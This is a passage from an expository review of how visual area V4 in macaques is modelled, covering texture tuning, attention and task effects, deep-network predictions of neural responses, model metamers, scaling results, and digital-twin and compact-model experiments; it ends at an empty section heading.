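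Sensitivity to texture best distinguishes V2 from V1, but it is even stronger in V4, the area that other experimenters were describing in terms of outlines. *Emergence of a contrast-invariant representation of naturalistic texture in macaque visual cortex* measured the difference between responses to texture and to noise, in units of the responses' variability. The average was −0.07 at V1 recording sites, 0.15 in V2 and 0.50 in V4. As Pasupathy and colleagues point out, nearly all of this work used uniform patches of texture. It therefore doesn't show how a V2 cell responds when an object's edge crosses its receptive field, and most photographs contain many such edges.

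### When the same image gives different responses

All the accounts so far treat a cell's response as a function of the image. Parker argued in 2020 that this is incomplete for V4. In Parker's account, some of V4's selectivity, including its tuning for curvature, is static and set by development and long experience. But V4 also changes which signals it passes on, depending on attention, context and reward.

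Parker starts from what a mid-level area has to achieve. It should pass on whatever later areas need to identify an object, and it should drop much of the rest. One can measure both using information theory. The information that responses carry about a set of stimuli is

I = H_total − H_ex

where H_total is the entropy of the responses, a measure of their variety in bits, across the whole set, and H_ex is the entropy when one stimulus repeats. If a cell has four equally likely response levels across the set, H_total is 2 bits. If it wavers evenly between two levels when the same stimulus repeats, H_ex is 1 bit, and the cell carries 1 bit about the stimulus. Parker applies this separately to the identity of the object and to the details of the image. V1 should score high on both, while later areas should keep the information about the object and gradually lose the details.

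The texture results fit this picture fairly well, since V2 was worse than V1 at telling individual images apart. V2 was better at telling texture families apart, but it can't have done this by adding information about the image that V1 never had, because it gets its visual input through V1. Ziemba and colleagues suggest that V2 makes the differences between families more explicit, so that a simple program can read them from average firing rates. Parker says the broader idea needs testing in more areas.

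What V4 should drop also depends on the task. In a typical experiment on attention, a cue shows the monkey which place or feature matters, and V4 cells then respond more strongly to a stimulus at that place or with that feature. How much this complicates a description of the cell depends on how the response changes. If attention only multiplies the response, the k of our invented cell might rise from 40 to 50 spikes per second while its preferred curvature and position stay the same, so "a sharp point at the upper right" would still be a good description. Parker regards such changes in strength as universally confirmed, but reports that other effects, such as a change in firing before any stimulus appears, are controversial.

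In one experiment in the review, monkeys saw coloured, oriented bars and had to choose left or right. A cue indicated whether to go by colour (red meant left, blue meant right) or by orientation (vertical meant left, horizontal meant right). The correct response to a blue vertical bar was therefore right under the colour rule and left under the orientation rule. As the choice approached, V4 cells encoded the response that the current rule required. The bar was the same under both rules, so no formula that takes only the image as input can predict the difference in V4 activity.

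Recent rewards also affect V4. Another experiment that Parker reviews compared V4's tissue layers while monkeys judged orientation. Signals in the upper layers were more closely related to the stimulus, and those in the lower layers to the animal's choice. A description based on the image alone may therefore fit some V4 cells better than others, even within a small patch of cortex.

The experiments with gratings and outlines mostly avoided these effects, because the animals were anaesthetised or only had to keep their eyes still. This was sensible, and some findings do not seem to depend on these conditions. The texture preference, for example, appeared both in anaesthetised monkeys and in awake people attending to a different task. But a model fitted under such conditions has not had to account for a change of rule. Parker recommends recording from populations of cells in several areas at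 once and tracking which information passes from one area to the next.

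## Deep networks as predictors of V4 responses

The curvature model of V4 can be used only after someone has traced an object's outline, and the spectral model makes the same prediction for a shape and for that shape turned upside down. In the early 2010s, artificial networks that recognise objects became available as another kind of model. They take raw pixels as input, so they can predict a cell's response to any photograph without anyone having to guess beforehand which property of the image drives the cell. These networks soon predicted V4 responses to photographs much better than earlier models. Researchers still disagree about whether they also explain V4.

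### How researchers compare a network with recorded cells

The standard method treats a cell as a weighted sum of the units in one layer of the network.

1. Show a large set of images to a monkey and average each cell's firing rate over several presentations. This gives one number per image.
2. Feed the same images to a network that has already learned to recognise objects, and record the activity of every unit in one layer. The network's own weights stay fixed from here on.
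3. Take some of the images and find the weighted sum of unit activities that best matches the cell:

   r̂(x) = b + Σⱼ wⱼ · aⱼ(x)

Here aⱼ(x) is the activity of unit j for image x, wⱼ is the weight on that unit and b is a baseline.
4. Use the same weights to predict the cell's responses to the remaining images, and compare the predictions with the recordings.
5. Correct the result for noise in the recordings.
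6. Repeat this for every cell and every layer. A layer's score is usually the median over cells.

Step 4 is essential because a layer may have thousands of units. A regression with more weights than images can fit the sample perfectly even if the cell's responses are random, but it will then fail on new images. Many laboratories also reduce the number of weights by compressing the layer's activity into a couple of dozen combined signals before fitting.

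The noise correction turns the score into a share of the explainable variance, the part that repeats from one presentation to the next. Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018), in *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, give a formula for a model with one fitted scale factor:

R² = (β² − s²/n) / (α² + β² − (m − 1) · s²/n)

There are m images with n presentations each, and s² is the average variance between presentations of the same image. β² is the sum of squared differences between the model's predictions and the mean response, and α² is the sum of the model's squared errors. Without noise, the formula reduces to β²/(α² + β²), the ordinary share of variance explained. The term subtracted in the denominator is the variation that noise alone would cause in the average responses. The much smaller term in the numerator is the part of the noise that the model fits.

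Suppose an experimenter shows 362 images four times each and finds s² = 0.8, β² = 100 and α² = 200. The uncorrected score is 100/300, or 33 per cent. Noise accounts for 361 × 0.2 = 72 of the 300 units of variation, so the corrected score is 99.8/227.8, or 44 per cent. Corrections for regressions with many weights use the same idea, but their details differ, and scores from different laboratories are hard to compare.

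A high score means that a weighted sum of the layer's unit activations predicts the cell's responses well, though no single unit may behave like the cell.

### Half the variance in V4

Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014) established this method in *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*. They recorded from 128 V4 sites and 168 IT sites in two macaques. The 5,760 test images showed 3D models of animals, boats, cars, chairs, faces, fruits, planes and tables, in varying positions, sizes and poses, on unrelated natural backgrounds. Each image appeared for a tenth of a second.

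They began with thousands of small convolutional networks, some with random designs and others selected by a search procedure for accuracy at recognising objects. In both groups, the networks that recognised objects better also predicted IT better, with a correlation of 0.55 for the random designs and 0.78 for the selected ones. This suggested that they could get a better model of cortex, without using any recordings, by building a network that was better at recognition. They then built a four-layer network that matched human performance on the task, choosing its design using a separate set of pictures with different objects and backgrounds.

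The third of its four layers fitted V4 best and explained 51.7 per cent of the variance, after correction for noise. The best earlier model, which combined pairs of Gabor filters and was meant to resemble V2, explained 34.1 per cent. The top layer fitted IT best and explained 48.5 per cent, nearly twice as much as any earlier model in the comparison. The researchers fitted only the weights in the final regression to the recordings.

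They also tested a hypothetical model given only the category of the object in each image. It predicted some of the variation in IT but practically none in V4. The third layer must therefore predict V4 responses because both respond to something in the images themselves, not because the network and the monkey both distinguish object categories.

These figures are for recording sites, and an electrode in an array often picks up several neighbouring cells at once. Even so, V4 no longer looked unpredictable. *Deep convolutional models improve predictions of macaque V1 responses to natural images* reports about the same figure for V1, 51.6 per cent, using the fifth of a network's sixteen convolutional layers. But *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* compared the two areas within one study and found that networks trained on a variety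 of tasks predicted V1 better than V4. So a gap remains, though it is probably smaller than the gap between the 40 and 10 per cent that Carandini and colleagues gave in 2005.

The order of the layers also roughly matches the order of the areas. In the same comparison of V1 and V4, the best layer for V4 was usually deeper than the best layer for V1. *Inconsistencies between human and macaque lesion data can be resolved* found that the first half of a network's layers predicted V4 better than the second half did, and that the reverse held for IT. But for networks trained on some tasks, such as finding edges or solving jigsaws, the same layer best predicted both V1 and V4.

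Yamins and colleagues also concluded that evolution and development may have shaped IT to recognise objects and V4 to supply whatever IT needs. This is an answer to Marr's complaint, and it comes with a working program of the sort he asked for. But it explains what V4 is for without identifying any feature that a V4 cell responds to.

### The curvature experiment on artificial units

Pospisil and colleagues looked for single units that resembled V4 cells in AlexNet, an object-recognition network from 2012. AlexNet has five convolutional layers followed by three in which every unit receives input from the whole previous layer. The researchers showed it 362 images of the closed shapes from Pasupathy and Connor's V4 experiment and fitted the curvature model to its units. Because a convolutional layer repeats the same weights at every position, they needed only one unit for each set of weights,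 or 22,096 in all. They left out units whose responses were much sparser or much less sparse than those of V4 cells.

The curvature model fitted many units about as well as it fits good V4 cells. One unit in the second layer seemed to respond most strongly to a sharp point at the upper left, and the model's predictions correlated with its responses at nearly 0.8. The median correlation across the 109 V4 cells was 0.48, slightly below that of most layers, but after correction for noise it was higher than that of every layer. In an untrained copy of the network with random weights, only about 14 per cent of units had correlations above 0.5. Training therefore produced much of the match, although AlexNet was trained only on photographs and labels, which did not mark the objects' outlines.

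A V4 cell also keeps its shape preference when the shape moves, but units in the early layers did not. When the researchers moved the shapes 13 pixels, the overall response of the unit that preferred points at the upper left was still 87 per cent of its maximum, but its shape preferences were almost unrelated to its earlier ones. A typical unit was as tolerant of changes in position as a typical V4 cell only in the last four layers.

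The researchers then ran 50,000 photographs through the network and looked at the ones that most strongly drove each of the units that best matched V4, a test that is very hard to do in a monkey.

| Part of AlexNet | What drove the V4-like units in photographs |
|---|---|
| Layer 2 | Lines at one angle, combinations of lines, textures |
| Layers 3 to 5 | Parts of object outlines, or whole circles such as wheels |
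| Layers 6 to 8 | Kinds of object, such as balls or animals with pointed ears |

The second-layer unit responded to lines at a particular angle, whatever they were part of. Pointed shapes had driven it because they contain long edges at that angle, so "a sharp point at the upper left" accurately summarized its responses to the test shapes but didn't describe what the unit responds to in general.

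The middle layers did better. One unit in the third layer responded to the rounded lower borders of pale objects, especially dogs' paws. One in the fifth responded to upward points, including wolves' ears and church steeples. Units in the later layers responded to more than curvature. The best photograph drove units in layers 6 and 7 four or five times as strongly as the best shape did, compared with about twice as strongly in layers 2 to 4.

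This is good evidence that object outlines are useful to represent, since a monkey and AlexNet differ in almost everything else, including what they have seen and how they learned. It is weaker evidence that the V4-like units compute what V4 cells compute. Pospisil and colleagues listed other V4 properties that still needed testing in the network, such as discounting corners formed where one object overlaps another and keeping the same shape preference when colour changes.

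If a network unit that passes the curvature test is really driven by dogs' paws, a V4 cell that passes it may also be selective for a texture or colour that is associated with some object important to monkeys. The curvature experiment couldn't have detected this, because its shapes had no texture.

Pospisil and colleagues also tested whether the units could replace the curvature model. For each V4 cell, they compared the best-fitting unit with the best-fitting curvature model on shapes held out from the fitting. The curvature model predicted responses better for 56 cells and the unit for 53, but the difference was clear for only 21 of the 109. On these shapes, the best of thousands of units did no better overall than the five-parameter curvature model. The unit's advantage is that it also works on photographs.

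### One black box for another

Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) write in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* that using networks to model cortex "effectively swaps one black box (the visual system) with another". The regression expresses a V4 cell's response as a sum over units that nobody has described. Even if the sum explained all of the variance, it would predict the cell's responses without describing the cell.

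The usual reply is that a network is much easier to examine than the brain. Pospisil and colleagues could test a unit on 50,000 photographs and trace its response back through the connections that produced it. They suggest using units to find hypotheses and then testing those hypotheses on cells. Based on the dog's-paw unit, for instance, one could vary the texture inside a shape while recording from V4. Digital twins of V4 cells have the same advantage.

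This is a strong reply to the problem of scarce data, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. A discovery about a unit applies to V4 only where the two respond alike, and they may do so on the images tested and on few others. This isn't a problem for someone studying the artificial network itself, because they don't need to compare the unit with a cell. In both cases, researchers still have to turn thousands of effective images into a description. Pospisil and colleagues nicknamed the fifth-layer unit "wolf-ear-steeple", which lists two things that drive it. Their common feature may be "upward points", but establishing that would take further experiments.

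### Good scores from the wrong features

Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, question whether prediction scores show that a network resembles the visual system at all. They borrow the example of a digital clock, which predicts the time on a mechanical clock perfectly but works in an entirely different way. In a typical comparison, the images differ in shape, colour, texture and much else at once, and the network gets a single score averaged over all of them, so the score doesn't show which features produced the good predictions. Bowers and colleagues want controlled experiments that change one property and test whether the network and the visual system react alike.

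Their main evidence comes from networks that learn shortcuts. In one study they describe, researchers added a small patch of pixels to photographs of objects and placed it so that its position indicated the object's category. A network trained on these images learned to rely on the patch. The researchers then compared the network with macaque IT, using a method that measures whether two systems treat the same pairs of images as similar. With suitably placed patches, the network scored about as well as networks trained on ordinary photographs, although the monkeys certainly weren't using patches of pixels to recognise objects. Bowers and colleagues also mention then-unpublished work that found a similar effect on regression scores.

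Another weakness of regression is that networks whose layers vary along more independent dimensions tend to predict cortex better, whatever their design or training, perhaps because the weighted sum has more independent features to combine. Even untrained networks often predict fairly well. This makes it harder to attribute a good score to training on object recognition, as Yamins and colleagues did, but their comparison of many networks on one set of images does show that recognition performance mattered there. Scores can also depend heavily on the dataset. Bowers and colleagues found that one network scored 0.783 on one set of V1 recordings, among the ten best, and 0.245 on another, where it ranked below 110th.

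Most of this evidence comes from V1 and IT, so it bears on the V4 figures only indirectly. Pospisil and colleagues' experiment is also close to what Bowers and colleagues ask for, because it varied only shape. The network partly passed that test, but networks have done worse on other controlled tests. *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) describes one in which moving the upper parts of an object below the others, without changing the parts themselves, changed how people classified it but not how the network did.

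One commentary defending the networks, co-written by Schrimpf, objects that Bowers and colleagues dispute the leading models "without producing alternatives". Wichmann, Kornblith and Geirhos (2023), in *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice*, take a middle position, arguing that a model should explain, predict and work on actual images, without sacrificing any of these goals for the others. In their response to the commentaries, Bowers and his co-authors deny that they want to abandon networks, but hold that the purpose of a model is explanation. They also reject the demand that every serious model must accept images as input. The curvature model, which is still the clearest description of some V4 cells, would not meet that demand.

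### Images that look the same only to the network

Bowers and colleagues' argument doesn't establish how large the hidden differences are. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, found a way to make them visible. They started with random noise and adjusted its pixels until it produced almost the same activity in a chosen layer as a photograph did. (The texture images for V2 were made in a similar way, by matching a list of statistics instead of a layer's activity.) The resulting image, which they call a model metamer, produces practically the same responses as the photograph from that layer onwards.

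Every layer of a recognition network discards some detail, and so does the visual system. If they discard the same kinds of detail, a person should be able to recognise the object in the metamer. Feather and colleagues tested this by asking volunteers to choose among 16 categories. Metamers from early layers looked much like the original photographs, but recognition fell from layer to layer and was close to chance for the last layers of standard networks. Many of these late-layer metamers looked like noise, though the network still assigned them to the right category.

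Training without labels made little difference. Adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered to mislead it, made the metamers easier to recognise, but not as easy as photographs. Other networks also mostly failed to recognise metamers made from a standard network's late layers. Much of what the late layers discard is therefore specific to the individual network.

Across 26 networks, Feather and colleagues compared how well each network predicted V4 responses with how well people recognised metamers from its best V4-predicting layer. The correlation was modest and not statistically significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons, and the same was true for IT. A likely reason is that the prediction scores come from fairly ordinary images, and two systems can agree on those while differing widely on others.

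This weakens the case for probing a network as a stand-in for V4, because unlimited probing will eventually reach images on which the two differ. It doesn't show that V4 cells would respond differently to the metamers, because the volunteers' answers depended on their whole visual system and nobody recorded from V4. A brain might also have peculiarities of its own, but nobody can yet make the equivalent images for one. Feather and colleagues doubt that such large peculiarities are unavoidable, since changes in training and design reduced them in networks.

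### Whether larger networks fit better

Better recognition eventually stopped bringing better models of IT, contrary to what the correlation that Yamins and colleagues found had implied. Linsley and colleagues tested 135 networks on recordings from face-selective parts of IT in two monkeys. The networks that were most accurate on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, predicted the cells' responses worse than some less accurate networks did. Maps of the responses showed that the cells responded to faces, other objects and things that go with faces, while the best-fitting units of an accurate network responded strongly to backgrounds.

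*Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) reports that networks explained more of the variance in IT as their accuracy on ImageNet rose to about 70 per cent, reaching about half, and explained less as accuracy rose further. Among the more accurate networks, neither the number of layers or weights nor the variety of training data accounted for the differences in fit. The decline isn't inevitable, because the 2023 study improved the fit by training networks to rely on the parts of each picture that people find useful. Neither study measured V4.

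Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, did include V4, with recordings from 88 electrodes. They trained more than 600 networks themselves, varying the size of the network and the amount of data, so that differences in training methods would not confuse the comparison. They then fitted a curve to the combined score for the brain areas:

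S = 0.48 − 0.55 · C^(−0.16)

C is the amount of computation used in training, in units of 10¹³ operations, and a perfect score would be 1. Each tenfold increase in computation removes about 31 per cent of the remaining distance to the ceiling of 0.48. Going from 10¹⁹ to 10²¹ operations raises the predicted score for fit to the cells from 0.42 to 0.45. Over the same range, the predicted score for how closely the networks' recognition errors resemble those of primates rises from 0.39 to 0.54, and its curve has no such ceiling.

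The ceiling of 0.48 is for the areas combined, not V4 alone. V4 gained more from scale than V1 and V2, but less than IT. Networks of different designs converged on similar scores, and training without labels led to the same plateau. The plateau could reflect the kinds of network and photograph used, and Gokce and Schrimpf warn that their curves may not hold beyond the sizes they tested. Their results differ from the decline that Linsley and colleagues report, possibly because that study compared published networks whose training methods varied along with their accuracy.

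More recent work has tried changing what a network learns. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) trains a network on video, layer by layer, and matches the area and duration over which each layer pools its signals to the size of its receptive fields. The V4 test used 211 cells and 480 natural images that the experimenters had turned into texture to varying degrees. A single network trained on one set of videos came close to the best scores in V1, V2 and V4. The comparison networks pooled over the whole image, and how well they fitted each area varied with the difficulty of the training task. This suggests that the training objective and the scale of pooling may matter more for V4 than network size, but the paper doesn't test whether the approach would keep improving with more computation.

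## Synthesised images and digital twins of V4 cells

A network can predict a V4 cell's responses to ordinary photographs but be wrong about images unlike any of them. Feather and colleagues used human viewers to test networks on such images. Other laboratories instead fit a model to a V4 cell, use it to make the image with the highest predicted response, show that image to the monkey, and record the cell's response. Neuroscientists call this a closed loop because the experiment ends with a new recording from the same cell.

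### How the loop works

1. A monkey keeps its eyes on a small spot while thousands of photographs appear, each for about a tenth of a second, and electrodes record from V4.
2. The researchers fit a digital twin. Usually they take a network trained to recognise objects and fit a readout that turns one layer's activity into a predicted response r̂ for each cell.
3. They start with an image of random noise, x, and calculate how r̂ would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. They adjust all the pixels a little in the direction that raises r̂, and repeat this many times:

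   x_new = x + η · ∂r̂/∂x

Here η is the step size. The program also keeps the image's contrast within a limit.
4. They show the finished image to the same monkey, mixed with control images, while recording from the same cell.
5. They compare the recorded response with the prediction and with the responses to the controls.

The limit on contrast is necessary because raising the contrast of almost any effective pattern would raise the prediction further. For a simple cell in V1, the best image can be calculated in advance. Among all images with the same total squared contrast, the cell's total, u, is largest when x is proportional to its Gabor weights, g, so the procedure should produce the Gabor pattern. u is lowest for the same pattern with light and dark swapped. Nobody has a formula like this for V4 cells, so researchers use the optimised image to learn which pattern a cell is predicted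 to respond to most.

Step 4 is a severe test of the twin because the optimisation will find anything that raises the predicted response, including the twin's mistakes. An image that exploits a mistake should do little to raise the real cell's response. *Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience* describes the method as a way to go beyond correlations towards causal evidence, since the experimenter chooses the image and can check the predicted effect.

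The loop bears directly on two of the five candidate causes. Experimenters no longer have to guess which stimuli to show, and they can test the twin on millions of images after the recording has ended. A loop without a twin has only the first advantage. In *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* (2026), the researchers scored each image by a cell's live firing rate, and a program used the scores to propose the next batch. One image generator produced objects and another textures. Working without a twin avoids any errors it might have, but each image and the blank after it took a quarter of a second, so an hour allows at most 14,400 images.

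### Driving chosen sites and cells

In 2019, Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo used models of V4 to synthesise images, then tested those images on V4 itself. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution samples?* describes their recordings from three macaques. The image set included 640 photograph-like grey images of 3D objects on natural backgrounds, from the same eight categories that Yamins and colleagues had used. The monkeys saw each image between 31 and 51 times. For each recording site, the researchers built a model from the internal activity of AlexNet and used it to synthesise new patterns.

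They ran two tests. In the first, called stretch, they tried to make one site fire as strongly as possible. In the second, they tried to make one site fire while keeping the others quiet. An image that excites all of V4 could pass the first test without revealing anything specific about the chosen site, but it would fail the second. The synthesised patterns made sites fire faster than the ordinary images had. In the second test, the researchers achieved considerable but not complete separate control over neighbouring sites.

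In *Deep learning-driven characterization of single cell tuning in primate visual area V4*, first released in 2023, Konstantin Willeke and colleagues studied single cells rather than recording sites. They recorded from more than 1,200 V4 cells in two monkeys over 100 sessions, each time lowering a thin probe with 32 recording points through the cortex. The twin's predictions correlated with the cells' average responses at only 0.43 on average, so for the closed loop the team picked the six best-predicted cells from a session and recorded from them again the same day.

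The control images for each cell were the seven crops with the highest predicted responses from 5,000 new photographs, matched to the optimised image in size, position and contrast. Across 55 cells in one monkey, the optimised images produced stronger responses on average than these crops or the images made for other cells. The twin predicted responses to these images as accurately as responses to ordinary photographs, with an average correlation of 0.61 for both.

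The optimised images showed patches of fur, grids, curves and shapes like eyes. Cells recorded at the same probe position seemed to have similar images. To test this, Willeke and colleagues showed 25 people two sets of nine images, one from a single session and the other drawn at random from the remaining sessions, and asked which set was more consistent. On average, people picked the single session's set for 73 per cent of the sessions, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The researchers also arranged all the images by similarity, using a network trained to ignore differences in rotation, position and size, and the images formed clusters. If V4 cells do fall into groups like this, a description of V4 could be much shorter than a list of its cells.

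These groups also resembled what early and middle units respond to in networks that classify images. As evidence about intermediate layers, this resemblance is partly circular, because the twin was itself built on a network trained to classify images. That network's training was adversarial, a method that also made metamers easier for people to recognise in Feather and colleagues' study. One reviewer of the V4 paper complained that it did not discuss this training. The recordings confirm that the optimised images drive the cells, but a twin built on a different network might have produced equally effective images that look different.

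### Images that suppress a cell

Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, searched for the images that drive each cell hardest and for those that make it fire less than it does at rest, which the first search alone doesn't show. They analysed 453 V1 cells and 394 V4 cells from monkeys that saw between 7,500 and 15,000 different images per session. They kept only cells whose average responses to new images correlated with the twin's predictions at more than 0.4. Nearly all the V1 cells passed, but only 205 of the V4 cells (52 per cent) did.

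So the V4 results describe the more predictable half of the sample. Karantzas and colleagues attribute the lower pass rate partly to V4's greater complexity and partly to missing context. Their V4 twin received only the central part of each image and no information about the images the monkey had seen just before. Context is one of the five candidate causes, and a lack of it may limit even a model with plenty of data.

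Many cells fire steadily while the monkey looks at a blank grey screen, so their firing rate can fall as well as rise. Other cells are nearly silent at rest and respond strongly to a few images. To separate the two kinds, Karantzas and colleagues ran 1.2 million photographs through the twins and measured how lopsided each cell's predicted responses were. They chose the cut-off for convenience, because the cells form a continuum. By that cut-off, 168 of the 205 V4 cells had graded responses on both sides of their resting rate.

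For these cells, the researchers looked for the photographs with the lowest predicted responses and also synthesised images that minimised the prediction. In the standard account of V1, a simple cell's total is lowest for its preferred pattern with light and dark swapped. A complex cell's rate, u₁² + u₂², is zero for any image that matches neither filter, so its least effective images should have nothing in common. Simulated cells behaved this way. The least effective images for real V1 cells instead shared a pattern that could differ from the preferred one in orientation, spatial frequency or texture.

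V4 cells showed the same kind of structure with more complex features. A cell might respond strongly to one arrangement of contours and fall below its resting rate for another, or for a particular texture or combination of colours. Karantzas and colleagues compared images using DreamSim, a model fitted to human judgements of which images look alike. The images that suppressed a cell were about as similar to one another as the images that excited it were. The researchers found no consistent relation between the feature that excited a cell and the one that suppressed it.

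The evidence for suppression is less direct than the evidence for driving images, because the monkeys never saw the newly synthesised suppressing images. Instead, the researchers took the test photographs the monkeys had seen, picked the one with the lowest predicted response for each cell, and confirmed that the recorded response was typically below baseline. A second twin of V4 with a different design also ranked the suppressing images near the bottom. Karantzas and colleagues cite a V4 study by Rabia Gondur and colleagues, who found preferred and "anti-preferred" images in other recordings, again with no obvious relation between the two kinds.

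To measure how much of a V4 cell's behaviour the two features capture, the researchers scored each of 200,000 computer-rendered scenes on its similarity to the cell's most effective image and to its least effective one. They then fitted the cell's predicted response as a weighted sum of the two scores. For cells with graded responses, this explained 23 per cent of the variance on average, compared with 4 per cent when they used two random images instead. For the sparse cells, it explained 13 per cent.

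Karantzas and colleagues say that these two features approximate the V4 responses well. That seems generous, since the features leave about three-quarters of the variance unexplained even though the target was the twin's own predictions, which contain no recording noise. Part of the shortfall may come from DreamSim, which could be measuring similarity by the wrong properties. Still, both features matter, because replacing either with a random image made the fit worse.

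An experimenter who looks only for images that raise the firing rate will therefore miss half of what such a cell does. Several features share the cell, but it is not polysemantic in the usual sense. A hypothetical cell might fire 20 spikes per second at rest, 50 for a curved edge and 5 for fine stripes. Later areas could tell the two features apart by the firing rate, whereas the activity of a unit that responds equally to cat faces and cars doesn't show which is present. But if an image contained both the curved edge and the stripes, the rate might be 35, which a weaker curved edge alone could also produce.

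Other cells could help resolve such cases. The images that most strongly drove or suppressed one cell often strongly drove or suppressed others too, including cells in a different monkey, which suggests that V4 cells draw on a common set of features.

### Outlines, textures and solid objects in one model

In *Integrative Characterization of the Topography of V4 Neural Codes Using Deep Learning*, Bian, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested one existing digital twin of V4 on the kinds of stimuli that several laboratories had designed, to see how preferences for different properties are related. The twin's data came from calcium imaging, in which active cells give off more light, over a wide area of V4 in three macaques. The twin predicts the activity of 3,048 small squares of cortex, each containing about 100 cells.

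The first comparison set Pasupathy and Connor's outlines against photographs of textures. For each square, Bian and colleagues calculated a texture preference from the average responses to textures, R_T, and to shapes, R_S:

TPI = (R_T − R_S) / (R_T + R_S)

The second comparison used about 30,000 images of computer-generated solid objects, with shading that made them look three-dimensional, and flat versions with the same outlines. Here the index used the best response to each kind:

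SFI = (R_solid − R_flat) / max(R_solid, R_flat)

A square with a best response of 0.10 to solid objects and 0.08 to flat ones would score 0.2. Both indices run from −1 to 1. A positive value means a stronger response to textures on the first index and to solid objects on the second.

Across the squares, the two indices had an average correlation of −0.59 when shading alone made the objects look solid, and −0.65 when the objects also had textured surfaces. Squares that responded more to outlines therefore tended to prefer solid objects, and those that responded more to textures tended to prefer flat surfaces. Bian and colleagues suggest that V4 processes an object's geometry and its surface appearance separately, in interleaved patches.

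If that is right, some of the properties that made V4 look complicated are not independent. The correlations imply that one preference accounts for roughly a third to two-fifths of the variation in the other. Experimenters who want to vary shape, texture and depth together may therefore have fewer independent dimensions to test than the full grid of combinations suggests. The study also shows how a digital twin can help when data are scarce.

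However, it can't show what single cells do, because a square that prefers solid objects overall may contain many cells that prefer flat ones. The result therefore has little bearing on whether several features share one cell. About a quarter of the squares also switched between preferring solid and preferring flat when the objects gained textured surfaces. Overall, the squares varied more across textures than across shapes, the reverse of what an earlier study found in single cells. Bian and colleagues did not test any of the new predictions in an animal.

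### A model small enough to read

All these twins can be criticised for replacing one black box with another. In *Compact deep neural network models of visual cortex*, Cowley, Stan and colleagues (2023) asked how small a twin of a V4 cell could be without losing much accuracy. *Nature* published the study in February 2026, according to Diamond of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory. The 2023 version describes three stages.

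1. The researchers trained a large model on recordings from three monkeys. The data came from 44 sessions, each with about 50 cells and 2,000 images, though they kept four sessions back for testing. The model averages the outputs of many networks that started from different random weights, so that their separate errors partly cancel. It explained 60 per cent of the variance in a typical cell after correction for noise, against 45 per cent for the best recognition network.
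2. They ran 12 million photographs through the large model and trained a small five-layer network to reproduce its predictions for one cell. This is called distillation.
3. They removed the filters that contributed least, retrained the network, and stopped when accuracy had fallen by 5 per cent. (A filter is a set of weights that a layer applies at every position in the image.)

The resulting compact models explained 55 per cent of the variance. Each had roughly 12,000 parameters, about 5,000 times fewer than the large model's 60 million, and typically 164 filters, few enough to draw in one diagram. When trained on the recordings alone, the compact models explained only 11 per cent. So a fairly simple model of a V4 cell existed, but there were too few recordings to find it directly. This is probably the clearest evidence in V4 that scarce data is a cause of the difficulty.

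Cowley and colleagues also tested the compact models in two monkeys. They used the models to select photographs and synthesise images that should strongly drive each of 78 cells, then showed them in later sessions. The photographs with the highest predicted responses, out of 500,000, drove the cells about 2.4 times as strongly as random photographs did, and the synthesised images drove them about 2.5 times as strongly. The models had predicted a larger advantage for the synthesised images, so they overestimated responses to images unlike photographs. Willeke and colleagues found a clearer advantage for synthesised images, perhaps because they chose their control photographs from a pool a hundredth of the size.

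In another test, the researchers used the compact models to design changes to a photograph so slight that it looked almost the same. The changes altered the pixels by an average of 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Those designed to raise a real cell's response raised it by 84 per cent on average, and those designed to lower it lowered it by 33 per cent. The researchers thus found effective changes among far more possibilities than anyone could test, most of which would presumably do very little.

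Models of different cells were similar in their first three layers and differed mainly after that, where the number of filters drops sharply. Cowley and colleagues call this drop the consolidation step. To test whether cells could share the early filters, they built one model in which all the cells used the same first three layers. Its accuracy levelled off at around 50 filters per layer, and it outperformed the recognition network with as few as 10. Much of the difference between V4 cells may therefore lie in how they combine a shared set of simple features.

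They then examined the components of the model of one cell, chosen because it clearly responded to dots. It responded best to three or four small dots towards the right of the image, and much less to large ones. None of the model's filters looked like a dot, so the preference for small dots had to come from a combination of filters.

The researchers found the combination by ablation. Switching off a single filter in the fourth layer almost completely removed the cell's preference for a particular size, but no single filter in the third layer had that effect. Most of the preference remained when they switched off 40 of the third layer's 54 filters together, and only about ten mattered much. Of the six most important, four each respond to one of the curved corners of a dot, and the other two reduce activity when there are long edges.

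1. The first two layers pick out edges and pass them to the third.
2. Each of the four corner filters produces activity slightly displaced from the corner it detects. With a small dot, all four patches of activity land on the same place.
3. The fourth layer adds up the six filters' outputs at each position and sets any negative total to zero.
4. The model adds up what remains across positions, and a large sum gives a large predicted response.

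Some invented numbers show why only small dots succeed.

| Dot | Output of each corner filter | Where the four outputs fall | Subtracted for long edges | Highest total at one position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 0.5 | Same place | 0 | 2 |
| Small | 3 | Same place | 1 | 11 |
| Large | 3 | Four different places | 4 | 0 (3 − 4 is negative) |

The explanation resembles Hubel and Wiesel's wiring scheme for V1. It supplies a mechanism as well as a prediction and a description, as those terms were used earlier, but the mechanism is that of a model. Cowley and colleagues confirmed that V4 contains cells that respond to dots, but they say only that such cells may carry out similar steps. A different circuit could produce the same responses.

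The example was also favourable, because a preference for "small dots" is easy to put into words and the researchers explained mainly the preference for size. The filters that didn't affect it presumably have other functions, such as responding to the number of dots or ignoring background texture. The model also has 12,000 parameters, far more than the eight of the Gabor function. The study gives good reason to think that V4 cells are simpler than the networks used to predict them, but researchers would still have to analyse the other models one by one.

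### From images to sentences

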